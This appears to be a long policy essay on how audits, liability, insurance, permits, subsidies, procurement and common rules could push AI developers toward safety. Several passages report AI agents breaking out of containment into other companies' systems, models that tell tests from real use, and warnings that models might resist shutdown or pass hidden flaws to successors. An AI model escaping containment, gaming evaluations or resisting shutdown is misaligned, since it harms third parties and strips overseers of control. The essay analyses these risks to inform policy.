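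Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable credit rating, which pressured rating agencies to be lenient. A verifier that wants to keep a customer faces the same pressure. Governments can threaten to withdraw its licence, but they need experts who can challenge its technical judgments to know when to do so. A shortage of such experts is a large part of the case for private verifiers.

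An invented example shows how large the expected penalty may need to be for a verifier to report faults honestly. The verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and will lose the contract if it reports a serious fault. If it hides the fault, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $40 million, for an expected cost of $2 million, so hiding the fault is more profitable. If officials recheck enough work to raise the chance to 20%, the expected cost becomes $8 million and reporting the fault is more profitable. Reporting is also more profitable at the original 5% if somebody else assigns the verifier and pays it the same fee whatever it finds.

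Supporters of verifiers point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that a faulty product would usually hurt the people who bought it, so buyers want the mark to be reliable. But many of the people an AI model could harm are not its developer's customers.

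Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But developers would choose and pay their insurers too. A lenient insurer can attract customers with low prices, and claims from a rare disaster may arrive long after the managers who set those prices have left. His proposal is most convincing where claims are frequent enough to reveal a misjudged risk within a few years.

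### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when a polluter no longer chooses and pays its auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and send the readings to the regulator. Each plant hired its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the work.

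The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. One continued under the old system. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the money did not depend on pleasing the plant.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements at the same plants soon afterwards.
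4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more when their readings agreed more closely with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, while the independent measurements showed that many of the same plants were well above it. Auditors working under the new rules were far less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

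Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. The researchers measured this in a separate survey after the trial, so the result did not depend on the auditors' reports. The largest reductions came from the plants that had polluted most, which also faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate readings.

This is stronger evidence than the comparisons from cyber insurance, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. But the reforms were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, or whether central payment would work without rechecking.

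### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI. A verifier that depends on an AI developer for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. A state could instead collect fees from developers and pay verifiers itself. Rechecking could also work for some tasks. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps people write malicious software, or inspect records to see whether a developer restricted access to a model's weights.

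AI safety is much harder to measure than smoke. Gujarat's auditors used established methods to compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit. There is no agreed measure of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so two honest verifiers may disagree, and paying them to agree could reward a shared mistake. A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Better incentives stop verifiers from hiding what they know, but they don't give verifiers a reliable way to measure the risk.

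There are also very few frontier developers. Random assignment works best with many qualified auditors, but people who understand the most advanced models often work, or hope to work, for the companies that make them. A developer might reasonably object if the state chose a verifier with ties to a rival. Rotation would make verifiers less dependent on one company, though each new verifier would need time to understand the company's systems and access to its secrets.

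Accurate reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could punish polluters. An accurate report on an AI model may achieve little if the developer can keep it private and release the model anyway. A certificate that reduces liability gives the developer something to lose only if failing a check removes that protection. The certificate would also have no effect on a model the developer uses internally, unless the verifier also checked internal deployment.

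Connecticut could test some of this during its pilot. If enough companies applied, the state could let half choose their verifiers and assign verifiers to the rest at random, then have a separate team repeat a sample of checks in both groups. Most of those companies would probably be ordinary AI businesses, so the experiment would be a better test of verifiers' honesty than of their ability to recognise a dangerous frontier model.

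## Can governments and buyers pay for safety?

Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that polluted too much. A government can also pay companies to be safer or charge them for being dangerous. It can make safety a condition of its own contracts, pay for safety work that rivals can copy, or charge for risk through taxes or tradable permits. AI companies can also promise in advance to give away extreme profits, which would make winning a race worth less. Each approach requires someone to measure whatever the payment depends on.

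### Charging for pollution by the ton

In 1990 the United States passed a law to cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The government gave plants free permits, each good for one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell or save its spare permits, and a plant that emitted more had to buy extra ones. The plants that could cut emissions most cheaply therefore had a reason to do most of the cutting. From 2000 the permits added up to a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

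Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Trading saved between 15% and 90% of the cost of conventional rules, depending on which rules researchers used for comparison. By 2021 emissions had fallen to 936,000 tons, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). The permits caused only part of this decline, since later regulations and changes in the energy industry also contributed.

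The government had no credible estimate of the benefits when it chose the cap. It expected to protect lakes and forests, but more than 95% of the benefit came from better human health. Monitors measured each plant's emissions continuously, plants paid $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit, and nearly all of them complied. A government can therefore set a useful limit without knowing exactly how much harm it will prevent, as long as it can measure what it is limiting.

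Earlier rules had been easier to get around. In the 1970s regulators limited pollution in the air near power plants, so utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys. These carried the gas away, and it fell as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind. An AI rule that covered only released models would leave a similar gap, because a developer could still use its most dangerous model internally.

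A ton of sulphur dioxide also does more harm in some places than in others. In *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.4 billion higher than it would have been without trading, because western plants had passed permits to plants in the more populated east. But Chan and colleagues also found that trading lowered compliance costs by $200 million and health damage by $170 million compared with a uniform emissions standard.

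The computing power used to train AI would be the easiest thing to ration, but the same amount can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. If developers could trade permits for it, the highest bidders would get them, possibly including the company racing hardest. Better training methods would also let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer permits. A tax on computing power has the same weaknesses, and a tax on the risk itself faces the measurement problem that Weil and Arnold raised.

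Companies also have to believe that the price will last. Court decisions and the regulations that followed destroyed most of the market for sulphur dioxide permits. If the same thing happened to AI permits, a developer that had spent heavily on safety because permits were expensive would lose part of its return.

### Paying for vaccines by the dose

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to pay extra for a product that does not yet exist or that nobody makes enough of. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay much and might demand a lower price once the factories existed.

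Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a manufacturer agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and in return received a share of the fund as a top-up on its early sales. The share depended on how much it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million of the roughly 200 million doses that poorer countries needed each year, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If the donors had simply added a fixed sum to every dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected the entire fund.

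By 2016 the scheme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, and Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives. It is unknown how many of those lives the commitment itself saved, because suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international alliance bought without such a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. This suggests that the money sped up the rollout, though it is only one comparison, and Kremer and colleagues helped design the scheme.

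Safety research that rivals can copy is like a cheap vaccine, in that society benefits when everyone uses it but its maker receives little of that benefit. A government could promise to reward the first company to build a good system for catching AI agents that go beyond their assigned task. To collect, the company would have to license the system to its rivals at close to cost, and the reward would grow with the number of developers using it.

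The weak point would be the official definition of "good". A company could tune its system to the test cases, and Kremer and colleagues warn that manufacturers with a nearly finished product may lobby for a specification that fits it. The vaccine scheme made countries pay part of the price, which also tests whether buyers want an untried product. Similarly, developers that had to use their own computing power to run a monitoring system would have some reason to reject one that passed the official test but failed in practice.

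So far, governments have mostly paid for AI safety research through grants. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. That is about $20 million, or roughly what Anthropic took in every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Grants suit early research because nobody can yet specify the result. But reviewers have to judge a proposal rather than finished work, and the researchers receive the money whether or not any developer uses their findings. A company can also label work it had already planned as safety research and apply for a grant to do it.

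Tsoy suggests a subsidy to correct an AI supplier's underinvestment in everyday safety, and taxes on the supplier and its customers could pay for part of it. Subsidizing downstream firms makes the product safer while they still do their own safety training, but once they have stopped, the money should go to the supplier.

### What could an AI safety payment count?

Tons and doses are good things to pay for because an outsider can count them and they are closely tied to the goal. AI safety has no unit as good, but a government could pay for several things related to safety.

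| What the government counts | Who could check it | How a company could collect without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on safety work | An auditor with access to company records | Relabel ordinary product work as safety work |
| Planted faults that a monitoring system catches | A laboratory that keeps its test cases secret | Tune the system to the kinds of fault the laboratory uses |
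| Dangerous requests that a model refuses | A testing laboratory | Train the model on familiar tests, or make it refuse harmless requests too |
| Protections against theft of a model's weights | A security inspector | Protect the systems on the inspector's list and neglect the rest |

All four are precautions or test results, not reductions in harm. Paying for precautions can still make sense when harm is hard to measure. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. The pollution seeping into the ground is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether a mine has installed the right equipment. Protecting model weights is probably the closest AI equivalent, because an inspector can check many of the protections directly and they block a known route to harm.

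### What the US government asked for as a buyer

A buyer can write its demands into a contract without putting a price on harm. The US government used this power in 2025 and 2026, but mostly for purposes other than protecting the public from dangerous models.

In December 2025, the White House budget director required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). The truth-seeking requirement might discourage sycophancy. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), agencies judge compliance from the seller's documents and should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. A seller could therefore win a contract by improving its paperwork without changing its model.

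The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, then proposed a clause under which developers could have earned federal money by giving up safeguards. Its March 2026 draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including the seller's safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The Pentagon had just made a similar demand of Anthropic.

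Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the broad licence in June. The new version concentrates on protecting the government's own data, so the government was mainly protecting itself, like the businesses that objected to Anthropic's data retention rule. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement gave an industry response in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

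The June version would also bind companies without a government contract, including the developer of the underlying model, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). This could give federal buyers more influence over a developer like Anthropic than their small share of its revenue alone would.

But a seller may be unable to check what its own supplier does. Baker Botts describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision. It had accepted that supplier's standard terms online and could not negotiate them, so the government would have learned very little about the model from the certification.

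A purchasing rule aimed at public safety could require an outside laboratory to test a model before the government pays for it. The rule would also have to cover the developer's other models, because otherwise the developer could sell the government a restricted version and offer everyone else a looser one.

### Would sharing extreme profits slow a race?

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extreme future profits. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

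| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that profit the company donates | Donation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would donate $488 billion a year, about 10% of its profit. If it has a 1% chance of ever earning that much, signing has an expected cost today of only about $650 million. Accountants would measure the profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could use contractual loopholes or clever accounting to avoid paying. A company could also sign and gain goodwill without changing how it builds or tests its models.

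The clause would do little to slow a race. In the simplified race with five firms, taking 10% of the winner's prize lowers each firm's spending on speed only from about 29% of its resources to 27.5%. Even a company whose profits equalled gross world product would donate 47% of them, and taking that share of the prize would lower spending on speed to about 22%. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs, and they want companies that sign to always have a reason to earn more. A promise meant to slow a race would have to take much more of the prize, as OpenAI's abandoned cap on investors' returns could have done.

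### When a limit works better than a price

A government that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result by setting a price or by ordering a quantity. Weitzman asked which is better when the government does not know what compliance will cost. With a price, companies do less when compliance turns out to be expensive, which limits the cost but makes the amount of safety uncertain. A fixed quantity makes the amount of safety certain but lets the cost vary. The better choice depends on whether unexpected changes in cost or in safety would do more damage.

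Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is σ²(C″ − |B″|)/(2C″²). σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of safety, C″ is how quickly that cost rises as companies do more, and |B″| is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. If the benefit falls faster than the cost rises, the result is negative and the government should set a quantity rather than a price.

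In this hypothetical example, a government wants a developer to test a model for ten weeks. The cost of each extra week rises in proportion to the weeks already done, and the government expects the tenth to cost $100 million. It can pay the developer $100 million for each week of testing or require ten weeks. The table compares the results for society as a whole under two assumptions about what the testing achieves.

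| Actual cost of testing | Weeks of testing if the government pays | If every week prevents $100 million of harm | If ten weeks prevent a $5 billion disaster and fewer prevent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% higher than expected | 8 | Paying is better by $25 million | Requiring ten weeks is better by $4.8 billion |
| 20% lower than expected | 12.5 | Paying is better by $25 million | Requiring ten weeks is better by $225 million |

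Paying is slightly better when harm falls steadily with each week of testing, because the developer adjusts to the true cost. But if harm jumps at a threshold, stopping two weeks early is a disaster. Weitzman makes the same point with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Paying airlines for each flight might be efficient, but too few planes could turn up.

A charge could therefore suit AI harms that grow roughly in line with use, such as spam or routine errors. A fixed requirement suits a model that could help someone build a weapon capable of killing millions, or weights that could cause harm after a single leak. In those cases, the government would do better to forbid release until the developer has particular safeguards in place than to let it pay to release without them.

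This argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If the critical week in the example is equally likely to be any of the first fifty, each extra week has a 2% chance of preventing the $5 billion disaster. That is worth $100 million on average, so paying is better again. The case for a limit therefore depends partly on tests that can show roughly when a capability becomes dangerous.

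Two other parts of Weitzman's analysis still favour limits for frontier AI. Prices work best when there are many companies with different costs, because those that can comply cheaply do more, but there are only a few frontier developers and they use similar technology. Limits also work better when safety is most expensive at the times it is most valuable. That could easily happen in AI, because delaying a powerful new model costs a developer most when its rivals are close behind. If the government offered a fixed payment for each week of testing, the developer would test least at those times.

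## Which AI safety decisions does no market correct?

A market can correct an unsafe decision only if someone able to punish the developer sees the difference in safety, people can trace the harm to its source, a company able to pay bears the cost, and both the company and the market survive long enough to adjust. The table applies these conditions to eight decisions and gives the main obstacle to correcting each one.

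| Decision | What fails | Could liability, insurance or payment restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors that customers notice | Usually nothing | Little need, because lost sales already push the developer to act |
| Making a chatbot less flattering | Users see the flattery but often like it | Liability can for severe harm, but small harms rarely reach court |
| Preventing misuse against third parties | The cost rarely reaches the developer | Liability can if victims can trace the harm, and insurers could require monitoring |
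| Releasing model weights that nobody can recall | The developer cannot follow later misuse or undo the release | Liability can in part, for developers rich enough to pay |
| Starting a training run | Outsiders do not see the decision | Compulsory insurance might, if the insurer inspects the plan first |
| Internal deployment | Outsiders learn of a problem only when it reaches them | Liability can for break-ins, and compulsory insurance with inspections might for the rest |
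| Letting a model help build its successor | The developer itself may miss an inherited flaw, and there may be no second chance | Hardly |
| Sharing safety research | Much of the benefit goes to rivals | Payment can, if the funder can judge the result |

### Decisions that affect customers and outsiders

When a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows who supplied the agent and can spend less on it next month. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers can improve safety much less for accidents like this, because market pressure already reinforces liability. But customers do not notice every error that hurts them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the example of a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and became less skilled as a result. A hospital might renew such a product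 for years, because its doctors do well while they have it.

Chatbot flattery is harder to correct because users may like it. Families have sued over the worst outcomes, but most harm from flattery is probably much smaller. If bad advice cost 100 million users $5 each, they would lose $500 million in total, but none would sue for $5. Lawyers could combine the claims, but they would still have to show that the chatbot's flattery caused the losses.

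When someone uses a model to harm a third party, the developer loses little unless a court makes it pay. Strict liability could force it to, but a fraud victim often doesn't know which model the fraudster used. Insurers could require developers to monitor for misuse, although some customers will resist, as some did when Anthropic kept their data for 30 days.

A developer that has published a dangerous model's weights can be more careful with its next model, but copies of the old one will still be in use. Making developers liable for what people do with those copies might make Google or Meta hesitate, but it would do little to stop a small developer with few assets or one beyond the courts' reach. Many insurers would probably refuse to cover this liability because strangers could misuse the copies indefinitely.

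### Decisions inside the company

Anthropic presents training to investors partly as a financial risk. Financial Express reports that the company warns them a run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success. By that measure, a run that produced a dangerous model on schedule would be a success. Anthropic also warns that models might resist being shut down, but investors can't tell from a general warning which run to worry about.

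Outsiders can see the effects of internal deployment when a model reaches someone else's computers, as one did at Hugging Face, and the victim may then have a legal claim. If a model instead weakened its developer's own safety tests, no outsider would have grounds to sue. An insurer with the right to inspect could look for such problems, but a developer has little reason to buy insurance against harm that nobody can trace to it.

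Letting a model help build its successor is the hardest decision for markets to correct. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. A court would struggle to connect an accident to a flaw that entered two models earlier, and an insurer would rely on tests the developer had no time to finish. A government could pay the developer to wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days, but Anthropic's business plan depends on models that improve their successors, so the government might have to pay an enormous amount for a long wait.

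### Why some harms may never have a price

Customers can learn which product is safer when failures are frequent enough to compare. Suppose one coding agent damages one job in 100 and its rival damages one in 1,000. After 1,000 jobs with each, a customer has seen about ten failures from the worse agent and one from the better, and knows which to buy. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe, and the careful one has a 98% chance, so investors could learn very little from two decades of clean records about which developer was careful. The careless developer would also have saved money on precautions every year, and could have used it to outgrow its rival. If a catastrophe leaves nothing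 to rebuild, investors will learn which developer was careless too late to act on it.

Making a developer pay after a disaster also requires someone to collect the payment. If a developer causes a $5 trillion loss, more than it can pay, a court can still order payment, and an insurer or parent company could cover part of the shortfall. If the disaster destroys the courts and the insurers, even a fully insured developer pays nothing. Insurance could run out well before that point. Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

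An AI disaster that endangered all of humanity would also endanger the developer's owners and staff, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. But if a developer had 5,000 employees and cared only about their lives, it would be counting only about one in every 1.6 million lives at risk. Its chief executive might also accept a small risk of death in return for a fortune, exposing everyone else to the same risk without that reward.

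Customers can refuse to buy a finished model, but they have no purchase to refuse when a developer trains a model or uses it for internal research. The cash that helps Anthropic afford a delay could also let it keep its best model to itself for a long time. Withholding the model would be costly at present, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Customers therefore still judge its recent work, but only after Anthropic has made its decisions about training and internal use.

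People not yet born cannot buy, sue or invest. Living people may care about them, but investors give distant harm very little weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $1 trillion loss in 100 years counts as about $7.6 billion today. A lower rate would raise that figure, but future people would still have no vote or legal claim. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction wrongs people who would otherwise have been born. If it does, those people will never exist to demand compensation, so only living people can act on their behalf.

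### Would financial markets give a warning?

An investor who correctly predicts a company's bankruptcy can make money by betting against its shares, but nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction sets the return on stocks and bonds alike at −100%. Investors who fear extinction therefore can't protect themselves by moving their money between assets, as they can with a war or a financial crisis, which usually hurts some assets more than others.

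Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing human extinction next year and will otherwise raise its developer's value by half. An investor choosing between the developer's shares and a government bond can ignore the 10%, because neither would pay anything if humanity went extinct. The model therefore raises the value of the shares relative to the bond by half, just as it would if it were safe. The risk affects only the investor's choice between saving money and spending it now.

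That choice affects interest rates, so Chow and colleagues are more hopeful about financial warnings than the argument so far suggests. They use a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift their spending between years. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A greater chance of extinction raises ρ, so people save less and borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

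In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year. A $10 loan at zero interest costs that person only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way when their own lives are at stake. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

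Interest rates would also rise on good news, since people who expect to be rich save less too. The forum post models a 30-year interest rate with a substantial chance of transformative AI in that period. Raising the probability that such an AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A rise in interest rates might therefore indicate that transformative AI is near, but it would be almost no help in predicting whether people will survive it.

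Even the first part of that warning is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. One commenter on the forum post objects that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that few traders have any estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues reply that traders who ignored it would be missing large profits, but they accept that prices would not have time to adjust if the catastrophe came overnight.

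I think the argument holds for this purpose. A rise in interest rates would make data centres more expensive for careful and careless developers alike, so it would not reward safety. Anthropic's listing also fits the argument, because the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still raised a record sum. But this is weak evidence, since investors may have dismissed the warning. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger.

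### Do smaller accidents give enough warning?

The best reply to the argument about repeated trials is that smaller accidents of the same kind may come before a catastrophe. An AI agent that will one day escape control completely may first break into a start-up, and its developer can learn from the break-in. The events of 2026 support this reply, because they gave developers a practical reason to improve containment before anything irreversible had happened. OpenAI held back training within weeks of announcing the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic searched its own test runs and found three more break-ins.

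Learning from the breach did not solve the problem quickly. In September another OpenAI model got past its safeguards and reached the internet. Other companies can't learn from an accident until they hear about it, and Google took about four months to disclose its break-ins. If models improve much faster than they do now, several new ones could arrive between an incident and its disclosure.

Small accidents also have to happen where people can see them. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Better containment prevents harm but also leaves outsiders with fewer incidents to learn from. A company could contain its models and still help outsiders learn by recording and sharing its near misses, though the risk of losing customers or being sued may discourage it.

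Early warning therefore protects well against careless agents and poorly isolated tests, where small failures are frequent and have the same cause as large ones. It protects much less when models pass hidden flaws to their successors, and not at all when the first serious failure leaves no chance of recovery.

### Would rivals and investors guard against a wider disaster?

Because developers share a reputation, a disaster at one could hurt them all. Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a serious accident at any of them would reduce the value of every one by 20%. A precaution that makes an accident at one developer one percentage point less likely saves that developer $2 billion on average and the five together $10 billion. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the developer skips it unless the others contribute.

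A shared reputation alone therefore does not make each company careful enough. Companies would have even less incentive to be careful if they expected a government rescue, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists among the things that can make them careless. The break-ins of 2026 also did not damage that shared reputation enough to scare investors away from Anthropic's listing.

Large investors have a broader interest in safety. Most institutions will in effect own shares in all the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and many also own shares in businesses that an AI disaster would damage. Suppose a pension fund has $5 billion in AI developers and $95 billion in other companies. A risky release would raise the AI shares by 4%, a gain of $200 million, but it would also have a 1% chance of destroying 30% of the value of the fund's other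 holdings, an expected loss of $285 million. The fund would oppose the release, while an investor who owned only AI shares might welcome it.

An investor who owns every developer also has no reason to care which one wins. In the simplified race with five firms, a single owner of all five would want each to spend as little as possible on speed, which would raise their combined payoff from a loss of about 0.71 to a gain of nearly 1. The result is extreme because one firm always wins in that example, however slowly they all go. But it shows why common ownership could in principle slow a race that each company would lose too much by leaving on its own.

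Investors have trouble getting companies to listen. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, and its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A fund that tracks an index cannot easily sell in protest, because it has to own whatever the index contains. The large investors whose views became public before the listing complained about the price, not safety.

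Investors would also need to know how much harm AI does to the rest of their portfolio. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's prospectus describes harms as possible costs to Anthropic, and he proposes a second document on the harm its products do to everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm. He has an interest in promoting this approach, but the gap he identifies is real. Some of the people in his examples, such as Kenyan workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content, were harmed without any effect on the value of a pension fund.

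Investors who own shares across the whole economy could help most with an accident that damages many companies but leaves the financial system intact. They offer little help against extinction, which would hit every fund equally, or against harm to people outside that economy.

### Can staff stop what customers cannot see?

Employees know about training runs and internal deployment long before customers do. They can object, refuse to do the work, warn the public or leave. This is the only reply that directly addresses the complaint that nobody is there to oppose an internal decision.

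An Anthropic researcher tried the last two options in September 2026, resigning and warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The warnings reached people who had paid little attention to the subject, but Anthropic still listed two months later. It postponed a training run after the listing, though it is unclear how much the resignation contributed.

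Resignations can also leave a company less cautious, because the people most worried about a plan are the first to go. Those who stay often own shares, as many of the employees who brought Altman back to OpenAI did. Anthropic's employees have their own class of stock, which lets them vote only on certain matters. They could use their influence to protect a safety decision or to help the founders overturn one.

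Staff have the most power while a company cannot replace them. If models take over most of the work of building new models, a walkout by researchers will disrupt the company less. Staff would then become less able to stop a dangerous plan just as the company gave models a larger role in creating their successors, and the other remedies are also weakest for that decision.

### Which safety research does the market pay for?

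A company can profit from research without capturing all of the benefit. Suppose a $20 million project would make agents less likely to exceed their instructions. The project is worth $500 million to society, but only $30 million to the company, through extra sales and fewer accidents. The company pays for it even though 94% of the benefit goes to others. Rivals may copy the method later, but the company can earn its money back in the months before they do.

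Now suppose another $20 million project would let governments detect whether a rival country had secretly started a large training run. It might be worth $5 billion to society but only $5 million to the company. The company turns it down, although it is worth ten times as much to society as the project on agents. Whether research goes ahead depends on how much of the benefit one company can keep, which may have little to do with how much good the research would do.

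The market tends to pay for work that makes models more reliable, harder to misuse or easier for a business to supervise. Some of this work also protects the public. Research on containing agents probably became more valuable to companies after the summer's break-ins, because customers, courts and governments had seen what a failure looked like. A charity that funds the same research may only be paying for work a developer would have done a few months later.

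Several kinds of research are much harder to sell:

- Methods for confirming that a company or a country has kept a promise to slow down. Their main value comes from an agreement among rivals, so no single developer can recover the cost from its customers.
- Ways to detect hidden flaws in models much more capable than today's. The work may take years and fail, and a company under pressure to release its next model has more urgent uses for its researchers.
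- Tests whose most useful result would be that nobody should build a certain kind of model. A developer that paid for one could be funding the case against its own product.
- Studies of harm to people who are not customers. A university and a charity produced Chakravorti's register, and no developer had an obvious commercial reason to do so.

Developers fund some research with no clear buyer because their managers care about the result or want to attract staff who do. It is hard to say how much research goes unfunded, because outsiders cannot see what companies spend on each kind of work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth alongside the risk of extinction, concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety and alignment, even under fairly conservative assumptions about how people value future consumption. The model takes the rate of economic growth as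 given and does not examine individual companies' budgets, so it supports more spending overall but does not identify which projects to fund.

A government or charity with limited money would benefit from asking what a developer would do without the grant. Companies will probably fund a better tool for stopping agents from deleting customers' files, but they probably won't fund a method for checking whether rivals have really paused unless governments first agree on a pause that needs checking.

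## What do common rules add where incentives fall short?

Customers, insurers and courts have little influence over a developer that uses a model only to build the next one, but a rule that binds every competitor can forbid that use directly.

A common rule also removes much of the penalty for going slowly. If Anthropic's main rivals had also had to wait six weeks, Anthropic's revenue would still have been delayed, but it would not have fallen behind them. So the firms in the simplified race would welcome a common limit that none of them would adopt alone.

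A rule can stop an act before it does harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* uses corporate law to argue for such rules. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the article argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover the harm a company does to others. Nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, so the article calls for licences, testing before deployment and a legal power to halt dangerous work. Weitzman's analysis also favours a fixed limit when harm rises sharply at a threshold.

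Giving regulators the power to forbid models also has a drawback. A company facing a charge can pay it and still release a model whose benefits are large enough, but if a regulator wrongly blocks that model, everyone goes without it.

### Why can't the companies agree among themselves?

Antitrust law is one obstacle to voluntary agreements between AI companies. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. They could treat a joint promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back better models as such an agreement, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei (2026) acknowledged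 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

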